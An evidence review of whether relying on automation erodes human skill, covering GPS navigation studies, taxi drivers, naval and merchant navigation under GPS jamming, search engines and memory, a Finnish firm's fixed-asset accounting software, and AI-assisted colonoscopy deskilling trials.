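*Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes an early experiment in which Toru Ishikawa and colleagues asked 66 people to walk to six places in a city, along routes of 157 to 325 yards with three turns each. Twenty-two people used a phone with GPS, 23 used a paper map, and 21 first walked each route with a researcher. The GPS users stopped more often than the map users, walked further and more slowly, and drew worse sketches of the routes afterwards. The people who had first walked each route with a researcher did best, but they had the advantage of having seen it before.

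The phone was probably part of the problem. Its screen was often too small to show both the walker's position and the destination, and many participants had never used such a phone. But in a similar comparison Ishikawa published in 2019, GPS users again took longer and strayed more often than people with paper maps, though this time they judged directions just as well.

Most other researchers have found that GPS helps people follow a route. The most recent meta-analysis, *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), lists eight experiments that measured how well people found their way while the GPS was working. The GPS users did better in six of them, and both exceptions were Ishikawa's. In one of the six, by Münzer and colleagues, people with turn-by-turn directions made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or compass but learned less about the layout.

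Drivers also seem to learn less about a route when they follow directions. *Smartphones and Cognition*, a review, describes an early simulator experiment by Burnett and Lee in which half the drivers studied a map for as long as they liked and then drove from memory. The rest saw the map for 20 seconds and then followed spoken directions. The guided drivers learned less, though some of the difference may be because the others had longer to study the map.

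Brain scans suggest one reason. Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, taught 24 people their way around Soho in London and scanned them the next day as they watched ten films of journeys through its streets. In five films they chose the way to a destination at each junction, and in the other five the researchers told them which button to press. When people chose the way, activity in part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering places, rose and fell with the number of onward streets available as they entered each new street. The researchers found no such relation when people followed instructions.

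People who follow satnav directions seem to do less of the thinking that builds a mental map. This is weak evidence of lasting harm, because someone who learns little about one street while following directions might learn the next one well with the device off.

### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Dahmani and Bohbot looked for a lasting effect by interviewing 50 regular drivers aged 19 to 35 to estimate each one's lifetime hours of GPS use, then testing them in two virtual mazes without GPS. In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. Participants saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair hid an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Someone who had learned that an object lay slightly to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who had learned to go left on seeing the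 pyramids would often go wrong.

Thirteen of the 50 participants came back after an average of 3.2 years. The table shows correlations between hours of GPS use and performance. For the 13, it compares GPS use since the first visit with the change in performance, adjusting for earlier GPS use and earlier scores. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

| Measure | All 50 drivers | The 13 retested |
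| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct choices, first trial with new pairs | −0.22* | 0.05 |
| Correct choices, second trial with new pairs | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| Accuracy of a map drawn from memory | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |
| Trials needed to learn the first maze | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The correlations for all 50 drivers are small. A correlation of −0.22 means that GPS use accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in how well people drew the map. The correlations for the retested group are larger but very imprecise. The figure of −0.68 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10.

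The results for the maze with the new pairs also differed between the two rounds. In the original tests, heavier GPS users did worse on the first trial but not the second. Over three years, they declined more on the second trial but not the first. The results for drawing maps and using landmarks are more convincing because they were consistent across both rounds. Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned the follow-up, and many participants had moved away. They cautioned against strong conclusions but still thought GPS use probably caused the decline.

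### Cause and effect

Alternatively, people who find it hard to learn their way around may use GPS more. Suppose, for example, that GPS has no effect on anyone's ability, and that of 100 drivers, half score 80 on a test of mental maps and half score 60. If 40 of the weaker drivers and 20 of the stronger ones use GPS every day, the daily users will average about 67 and the others 75. A researcher who tested them only once might wrongly conclude that GPS had lowered its users' scores by about eight points.

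Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out by asking the drivers to rate their own sense of direction. The ratings were unrelated to hours of GPS use (correlation 0.07), so Dahmani and Bohbot argued that people weren't using GPS to make up for a weakness. But the ratings were a poor measure of ability. In one maze, they had no significant relation to any result. In the other, people who rated themselves more highly did worse on the second trial with the new pairs. Drivers with poor spatial memory may therefore have used GPS more without thinking of themselves as bad navigators.

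Miola and colleagues could not settle the question by pooling the research. They reviewed 23 studies and combined results from 18.

| Outcome | Correlation with GPS use | 95 per cent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the environment, such as drawing a map or pointing | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding, usually with GPS working | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

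Studies of how well people know their environment gave different results depending on their method. All five studies that compared people by how much they used or looked at GPS found that heavier users knew less. In the six experiments that gave GPS to some people and not others, GPS users did worse in two, at least partly better in two, and no differently in two. We would expect roughly this pattern if the link arises partly because weaker navigators choose GPS. However, one of the two experiments in which GPS users did better let them keep the device during the test, so it could not show what they had learned. Miola and colleagues also rated about 70 per cent of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

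Some more recent studies don't find even a correlation between relying on GPS and navigating poorly. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, healthy older people who relied more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on navigation tests. They may have built up their skills before GPS existed. *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities* (Dolan, 2024) reports another study in which reliance on GPS was unrelated to wayfinding ability.

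The best way to rule out reverse causation would be to assign people at random to use or avoid GPS for several months, then test everyone without it in an unfamiliar place. Retesting the same people, as in Montreal, helps because it compares each person with their own earlier score, but something else may have changed between the tests. For example, someone who became a parent in that time might use GPS more and also do worse in a maze because they are tired.

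*Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses* (Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues, 2018) came closest to that experiment. The researchers asked 17 people to navigate with GPS displayed in smart glasses for at least three hours a week, while 16 others walked without GPS. After 10 to 12 weeks, they found no effect on how well people navigated a virtual city unaided. The GPS group had weaker links between the hippocampus and some other brain regions, but the researchers ran over 120 comparisons without correcting for chance and described this result as exploratory.

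This is mild evidence against rapid skill decay. The researchers did not assign people at random (those who already wore glasses went into the comparison group), and a study this small could easily have missed a moderate effect. The GPS users also averaged only 33 hours with the navigation app, while some motorists use one for hours every day.

### What taxi drivers show

Studies of London taxi drivers often come up in arguments about GPS, although they tested the effect of learning a city without it. Trainees spend about three or four years memorising some 25,000 streets to qualify for a licence. In 2000, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues found that the rear part of the hippocampus was larger in taxi drivers than in other men. In 2006, they found a similar difference between taxi drivers and London bus drivers, who spend as much time in traffic but follow set routes.

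To test whether people with unusual brains are simply more likely to become taxi drivers, Katherine Woollett and Maguire scanned 79 trainees before and after training. The 39 who qualified had started out much like those who failed, but only they showed growth in the rear of the hippocampus. This is good evidence that intensive practice builds the skill and changes the brain. It doesn't show that GPS shrinks anyone's hippocampus, since ordinary motorists never had that much practice.

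*How Do In-Car Navigation Aids Impair Expert Navigators' Spatial Learning Ability?* (Ying, Dong and Fabrikant, 2024) tested the effect of navigation aids on experts more directly. It compared 13 Beijing taxi drivers who preferred to keep their navigation aid on constantly, for an average of 5.5 hours a day, with 11 who used one only when they needed it, if at all. The drivers, who had about 20 years' experience each, watched videos of drives through an unfamiliar city. The constant users looked at the scenes in much the same way as the others but remembered less about the landmarks, routes and layout.

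The two groups gave similar ratings of their own sense of direction, but the Montreal results suggest this is little reassurance. The constant users were also four years older on average. Nobody had tested either group before they started using navigation aids, so the title's claim that the aids "impair" learning goes further than the evidence.

### The sextant and the US Navy

Sailors far from land can find their position with a sextant, which measures the angle between a star and the horizon. A star 50 degrees above the horizon is 40 degrees from directly overhead. Each degree corresponds to 60 nautical miles, so the ship is somewhere on a circle with a radius of 2,400 nautical miles, centered on the point on the Earth directly beneath the star. The navigator looks up that point in an almanac, using the exact time. A second star gives a second circle, and the ship is at one of the two places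 where the circles cross, which are usually so far apart that only one is plausible. An error of a sixtieth of a degree in the measured angle moves the circle by one nautical mile.

GPS is much quicker and more accurate than celestial navigation, and it works under cloud. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on the subject in 1998, and the Navy stopped teaching it altogether in 2006. The Navy resumed teaching it to ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy brought the lessons back in 2015 because of concern that an enemy could interfere with GPS.

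In the meantime, some officers never learned celestial navigation because the Navy had decided they wouldn't need it, a case of never-skilling by policy. Merchant officers still had to learn it for their licences. The Navy's reversal shows that its leaders changed their minds about whether officers needed the skill, but the loss of a ship didn't prompt it, and there are no published tests of how well officers from the gap years could navigate without GPS.

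### What happens when the signal fails

The 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a clearer case of need. The cable to its GPS antenna came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda, and the receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The crew didn't notice for more than 34 hours, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The officers had other instruments that would have revealed the error. American investigators blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automated equipment, an example of automation bias.

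Deliberate interference has since made such failures more common. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, reports that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day in November 2026, and that international shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional techniques. The companies evidently think their crews need the practice, but this doesn't show how much skill the crews have lost.

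Ships can lose the signal far from any war. On the night of 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach in California reported GPS outages. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe a container ship whose reported position jumped about so much that its apparent speed exceeded 100 knots. The likely cause was a scheduled American test that the crews may not have known about. All the ships reached port safely, but the disruption lasted only about an hour and visibility was good. Haley and Goward think crews should practise navigating without GPS. (Goward runs a foundation that campaigns for more resilient navigation.)

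Neither incident shows that crews need a sextant. Even a good navigator using one may be a mile or two off, which is fine in mid-ocean but dangerous in a shipping lane. Near a coast, crews can use radar and take compass bearings on landmarks. The backup for GPS might not have to be a human skill. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* argues for using signals from communications satellites and mobile-phone masts instead. Until ships carry such a system, someone on the bridge has to notice when the displayed position is wrong and work out the right one.

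### Scores for drivers and navigators

Taxi drivers count as drivers here, and professional navigators are the officers who navigate ships.

| Claim | Drivers | Professional navigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disuse | Supported: most of the Beijing drivers who used navigation aids sparingly still turned them on in unfamiliar areas, where they had most to learn | Mixed: the US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation for several years, but merchant officers still had to learn it |
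| Loss | Mixed: heavy users often know less about their surroundings, but nobody has shown that GPS caused a lasting decline | Untested: nobody has measured how well crews fixed positions before and after GPS |
| Need | Mixed: most lost drivers can read signs or ask someone, but a hunter in the Arctic may have no such help | Supported: ships regularly lose the signal, and crews must then find their position another way |
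| Net harm | Unsupported: people usually find their way at least as well with GPS | Untested: nobody has compared the groundings GPS prevents with those it causes |

The score for net harm to drivers depends on what counts as a good result. The experiments measured wrong turns, distance and time, which matter to someone trying to reach a destination, but those measures leave out how well the driver knows the town afterwards.

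## Search engines and accounting software

Drivers who follow satnav directions tend to learn less about the places they pass through. The American writer Nicholas Carr had a broader worry, that getting information from the web weakens people's concentration. In *Is Google Making Us Stupid?* (Carr, 2008), an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that he had been online for more than a decade and that his concentration now often drifted after two or three pages of a book. Many of his friends said the same, and a pathologist told Carr that he had lost the ability to read *War and Peace*.

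Carr admitted that such stories don't prove much and that the long-term experiments were still to come. His essay contains at least four testable claims.

| Carr's claim | A suitable test |
| --- | --- |
| Web users skim instead of reading at length | Compare how much of a text people read online and in print |
| Skimming weakens the ability to concentrate on a long text | Give heavy and light web users the same reading test, on paper, several years apart |
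| Web use changes the brain's circuits | Scan people before and after they take up the web |
| People need deep reading in order to think deeply | Compare the reasoning of similar people who do and don't read at length |

The claim about brain circuits matters least, because learning almost anything changes the brain. As evidence of skimming, Carr cited a University College London study of computer logs from two research sites. Visitors typically read one or two pages of an article or book and then left. But the logs couldn't show whether people later read the articles they saved, or whether earlier scholars had leafed through printed journals in much the same way.

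In 2018, Pablo Delgado and colleagues pooled 54 studies comparing reading on screens with reading on paper, and found that people understood texts slightly better on paper. This difference between the two media doesn't show that years of reading on screens make people worse at reading books.

### Four experiments on memory

The best-known experiments on search engines tested memory, which Carr's essay hardly mentions except when he cites Plato on writing. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four of these experiments in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011).

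In the first experiment, students answered easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. They then pressed a key to indicate the colour of words on a screen while keeping a six-digit number in mind. They responded more slowly to computer words such as "Google" than to unrelated words, especially after hard questions. Words already on someone's mind are more distracting, so Sparrow and her colleagues concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet.

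The other three experiments tested what people remember. In the second, students typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed it would erase the statements recalled more of them later than those who believed it would save them. In the third, the computer told students after each statement whether it had saved or erased it. Later, they were best at spotting changes to the statements they thought it had erased.

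In the fourth experiment, the computer showed students which of six folders it had saved each statement in. Students remembered the folder more often than the statement itself, but the test made the folders easier to remember. Students had to recall the statements without any prompt, while the folder questions, such as which folder held the statement about the ostrich, included a reminder and had only six possible answers.

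None of the memory experiments involved a search engine. The British Psychological Society pointed out that people might have done the same if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend.

### What failed to replicate

In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including Sparrow's experiment with coloured words. In that replication they tested 234 people and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that they had changed the design by showing each word several times and by asking people to remember one number for a whole block of words instead of a new number for each word. She also thought the computer words, which dated from 2006, were obsolete.

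Hesselmann (2020) tried again in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, using new words, each shown once, and a new number each time. After hard questions, people took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to other words, so the predicted delay did not appear. By his calculation, the results favoured no effect over an effect by about five to one. He tested 117 people but analysed data from only 89, because he set an age limit after seeing that many of the students' relatives were much older than the original participants.

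These two failures concern only whether hard questions make people think of computers, though they are often taken as evidence against the whole idea of a "Google effect". The separate experiments on saved and erased statements also have a mixed record. KQED, an American broadcaster, reports that several researchers at a 2018 psychology conference said they had failed to find better memory for deleted information.

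Later experiments suggest why the results varied. People remembered saved statements less well than erased ones if a practice round had shown them that the computer saved files reliably, but not if it had shown that saving was unreliable. Perhaps some of the failed replications used a computer that people didn't trust.

### Whether memory gets weaker

Even where the effect appears, it is poor evidence that memory has weakened. The students in the third experiment remembered more when they expected to lose the information, so they were evidently able to remember it. They seem to have put less effort into statements they could look up, as someone with a shopping list doesn't bother to memorise it.

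This habit can still hurt performance. The review *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* reports that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start. In Trattner's terms, this is a tool-removal cost rather than a lasting loss of memory.

*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), the most recent meta-analysis on the subject, combined 35 comparisons from 22 published articles, with 30,889 participants. It described the average effect as moderate, but individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. The average can't show whether memory declines, or by how much, because the comparisons measured very different things, including memory, confidence and brain activity. One category included both Sparrow's experiments and a smartphone-based memory course for older people.

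Gong and Yang also describe a better test, a randomised trial by Slegers and colleagues in which older people with no experience of the internet learned to use it. The researchers found no effect on the participants' cognitive abilities. This is mild evidence against harm, but it is of little use for judging the effect on people who have used search engines since childhood.

### Mistaking access for knowledge

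Search engines may have a clearer effect on how much people think they know. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked some people to look up explanations online, such as how a zip works, and asked others not to use the web. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics, such as the weather, without help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, although their searches were unlikely to have taught them about those topics.

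PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes a related experiment by Adrian Ward, in which people answered ten general knowledge questions with or without Google. The Google users got more answers right and were afterwards more confident in their own memory. Scoring better might itself have raised their confidence, so Fisher's experiment, which used unrelated topics, is a stronger test.

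Plato's Thamus predicted similar overconfidence among readers. Neither experiment shows that searching made people less knowledgeable. But people who overrate what they know may not realise when they need to check something, which makes gaps in their knowledge more dangerous.

### Accountants without their software

In 1998, ten years before Carr, the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton made a much narrower prediction that people who relied for years on software for expert decisions would develop less expertise of their own. A Finnish firm later tested this by accident when it took such software away.

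*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees that also did accounting for other companies. Some of its accountants kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. A company spreads the cost of a machine over several years, but the yearly amounts in its accounts and on its tax forms can differ. If it writes off €10,000 of a €100,000 machine in its accounts in the first year but €25,000 for tax, an accountant must record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. The firm's software calculated both amounts and filled in the tax forms.

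In 2015 the firm replaced this software with a general accounting system that didn't do the job automatically. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) says that the accountants had used the old system for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The research supports a narrower claim, because the lost tasks were all part of fixed-asset accounting and the 2018 paper identifies only three people who had worked with both systems. The team's later, more detailed paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), also gives a shorter period of use, from 2008 to 2015.

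The firm lost its expertise in several ways. One accountant had forgotten how to do the work by hand. Another had always used the software and never learned, which is called never-skilling. The employee responsible for keeping up with the rules left soon after the firm decided to drop the software, taking some of the expertise with them.

### Why nobody noticed

The loss of skill went unnoticed because the software worked well. The tax office accepted its reports, and when officials had a question, the software often had an answer ready for the accountant to copy. Its supplier updated it whenever the law changed, so the accountants saw little point in paying attention at training sessions. They rarely used the feature that explained its calculations. Managers encouraged most of them to attend outside training but didn't require it, and never tested their skills.

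When the firm planned the new system, the accountants couldn't list every feature they needed because they didn't know everything the old one did. One omitted "luxury feature" had recorded the differences between the two sets of write-offs. Nobody recorded them for two years, according to the 2018 paper. Clients and the tax agency eventually asked why the balance sheets didn't match.

Poor planning contributed to this mistake. A firm with highly skilled accountants could also forget to replace a feature, although the accountants would probably notice the missing entries sooner.

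To repair the damage, the firm hired consultants from the old software's supplier, who traced the missing amounts and corrected the reports. The accountants studied tax law, worked backwards from old reports to see how the software had produced them, and wrote manuals. Managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The recovery was easier because the supplier still had the expertise the firm had lost.

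### How reliance and skill loss feed each other

In their 2023 paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used 25 interviews with 16 people to explain how the loss had built up:

1. The work was tedious, so the accountants handed it to the software.
2. The software was reliable, so they stopped worrying about it.
3. They paid less attention to what it was doing, to changes in the rules and to whether its reports were correct.
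4. Their skills faded, which made the work harder to do by hand and the software harder to give up.

Managers went through a similar process. The software saved time without causing visible problems, so they saw no reason to enforce training, and skills faded further. The researchers think the process can also run the other way. An accountant who keeps practising gets faster, finds the work less of a burden and needs the software less.

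This explanation is plausible, but the interviews don't establish that skill loss increased reliance. The accountants might have relied on the software just as heavily if they had kept their skills, because it saved them so much work. To find out, researchers would have to measure both skill and reliance several times while the software was still in use. Here they depended mostly on people's memories, and only four employees had experienced the loss themselves. Professional accountants outside the firm found the explanation relevant to their own work, but that doesn't test whether it is correct.

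The case of one firm shows that qualified professionals can lose a skill for which they are legally responsible without their managers noticing, but not how often this happens. Firms that keep their software may never discover a loss, and firms whose accountants stay in practice have no crisis for researchers to study. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite earlier studies in which long-term users of auditing software lost knowledge, but also one that found no deskilling from general business software. They suggest comparing firms that dropped the same software with firms that kept it.

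### Scoring Carr and the accounting warning

The accounting scores below apply only to the Finnish firm.

| Claim | Carr on the web | Accounting software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disuse | Mixed: visitors to two research sites skimmed, but nobody had comparable records for print | Supported: the accountants stopped doing the calculations and rarely checked them |
| Loss | Untested: the best-known experiments measured memory and confidence, not the ability to concentrate on a book | Supported: one accountant forgot the work and another never learned it, though nobody tested them before and after |
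| Need | Untested: nobody has shown how much deep reading a person needs in order to think well | Supported: the accountants remained legally responsible for the reports and had to do the work by hand |
| Net harm | Untested: Carr called the web a "godsend" for his research, and nobody has weighed such benefits against the losses he feared | Untested: nobody has compared the years of saved work with the cost of the errors and retraining |

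The accounting warning has held up better partly because it is easier to check. It concerns a particular kind of work, and removing the software showed what people could do without it. Carr's warning covers almost anyone who reads online, and those readers have never all had to manage without the web.

The accountants' need for the skill also came from a business decision. The firm could have kept the old software or bought an equivalent, as they wanted. In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024), their manager still considers the software highly beneficial and blames the trouble on complacency.

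## Computer aids in clinical diagnosis

The Finnish accountants let their software do a whole job. Most computer aids in medicine only give advice, and the doctor still examines the same scan or trace and makes the decision. Doctors therefore keep practising more of their skills than the accountants did, but they also have more chances to accept bad advice. Studies of the older aids mostly measured how the advice affected doctors' decisions, not how well doctors performed after the aid was removed.

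### Electrocardiograms and mammograms

Computers have interpreted electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, since the 1960s. In 2003 Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti published an experiment in which 30 trainee doctors read electrocardiograms with and without the computer's interpretation. They identified 55 per cent of the findings correctly with it and 49 per cent without. But when the computer was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 68 per cent of the time if they had seen its interpretation and 35 per cent if they hadn't. This effect, called automation bias, can occur the first time a doctor uses the computer.

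Mammography software, which American regulators first approved in 1998, marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray for a radiologist to check. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied how radiologists performed with the software's help, using about 429,000 mammograms from 43 American centres, seven of which adopted it. At those seven, the share of healthy women who got the all-clear fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent and biopsies rose by about a fifth, without a clear rise in cancers found.

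Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues (2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without the software. The software raised the 44 weaker readers' detection of the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but the six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. These readers may have treated unmarked areas as safe, which would again be automation bias.

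Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 626,000 digital mammograms read with and without the software and found no overall benefit from it. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways were worse at detecting cancer when they used it. This does not show deskilling, because they did better unaided. None of the three studies tested the same radiologists unaided before they had the software and again after they lost it.

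### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known test of unaided skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Newer AI software marks suspected growths on the live video. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned in 2019 that such aids might deskill doctors.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after,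 leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

| Period | AI | Examinations | Examinations that found an adenoma | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI arrived | Off | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
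| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. In examinations without AI, the rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a relative drop of about 21 per cent.

Doctors with higher adenoma detection rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* describes Dutch data suggesting that the protection lasts up to ten years. The rate is the share of patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma, not the share of adenomas that the doctor finds. If 40 of 100 patients have adenomas and a doctor finds them in 28, the rate is 28 per cent, although the doctor has found adenomas in 70 per cent of the patients who have them. The rate can therefore fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer of their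 patients have them.

### Could something else explain the fall?

Patients examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger than those examined earlier (a median age of 59 instead of 62), which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. However, the researchers didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for risk.

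The workload changed as well. The centres did 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, gave the number of colonoscopies as one reason not to blame AI alone. Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Some of the extra examinations probably replaced screening work that the study didn't count, so the doctors' total workload may have risen less than the number of eligible examinations. But the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing. Patients from a waiting list might also have been at lower risk.

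Chance is a less likely explanation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be small but is unlikely to be zero. However, the interval assumes that the examinations are independent, and a few doctors performing poorly over one winter could affect hundreds of them. The fall also varied widely between centres, as their rates show (some are calculated from the paper's totals).

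| Centre | Before AI | After AI, with AI off | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Without Centre 3, the fall would be 4.5 points and no longer statistically significant. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 among the 14 men. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the decline may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell furthest at the best centres, but not why the average fell, since nobody had picked these centres for their good results.

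The biggest weakness is the lack of a control group of centres that never received AI. The examinations with AI offer a partial check. If AI had weakened only doctors' unaided work, detection with AI should have been at least as high as the earlier 28.4 per cent. It was 25.3 per cent, though the difference was not statistically significant, so something may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Possible causes include lower-risk patients, a heavier workload, or doctors having started to search less carefully in all examinations.

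### Lost skill or less effort

Even if AI caused the whole fall, three months is a short time for veteran endoscopists to lose a skill, especially when they were still doing almost half of the counted examinations without AI. The skills in Tatel's pooled studies mostly faded more slowly, even though the people studied usually had no practice.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on. If the Polish doctors kept that habit when working without AI, patients would be worse off, but the doctors might perform as well as before once they paid more attention, whereas doctors who had lost the skill would need retraining.

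Omer Ahmad, in the journal's linked commentary, called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025). According to Margondai and colleagues, critics objected that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, and neither did the number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer.

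These objections are weaker than they sound. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20 per cent, almost the same as the relative fall in the detection rate. This drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.07) because the number of adenomas varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

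Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, proposed "skill reallocation" as another explanation for the result. Doctors who trust AI to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining and judging what they find. The Polish study didn't measure whether doctors got better at those tasks, so this remains a guess. They recommend regular periods of work with AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it.

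The Polish researchers had told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", but in their reply to the letters they described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### Norway and Japan found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers recorded the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

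| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after giving up AI than before using it. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of up to 24 per cent in the odds of finding a polyp. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31 per cent. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, although the two studies measured different things. If AI mainly made doctors careless about tiny growths, the Norwegian study would not have detected this. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

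Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. But a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), found no decline even among doctors who were still using AI. It followed a hospital that put the software in half its endoscopy rooms for three years, and compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. In the unaided examinations, doctors who had begun with high detection rates improved further, and those who had begun with low rates showed no significant change.

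Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide some harm. The study took place at one hospital, and its authors included developers of the software, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out. (The editorial also says the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 were very experienced.)

A better test would be to choose at random which centres get AI first. Each centre would keep some days without AI, and researchers would compare unaided detection at centres that had AI with detection at centres still waiting for it. A national change in patients or workload would affect both groups.

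### How much AI helps when it is on

Even a real loss of unaided skill might be worth accepting if AI finds enough extra adenomas. According to Inside Precision Medicine, a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 cases found an adenoma detection rate of 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without. But ACP Gastroenterology's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) reports that doctors in these trials did not find more of the advanced growths.

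Results in everyday practice have been less consistent. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, in which experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 38.4 per cent of patients when they used AI and 37.7 per cent when they did not.

Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023) also found no benefit at Stanford, in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*. The detection rate at one unit was 41.8 per cent before it got the software and 40.1 per cent while it was using it. Ladabaum and colleagues compared the unit with its own earlier results and with five other units that had no AI, so the study was not a randomised trial, although Margondai and colleagues call it one. The estimate was imprecise enough to allow for a moderate benefit. Ladabaum and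 colleagues worried that AI might have given doctors "a false sense of comfort" and led them to inspect the bowel less thoroughly. Stanford returned the devices after three months and could then have tested unaided detection again, but the paper reports no such test.

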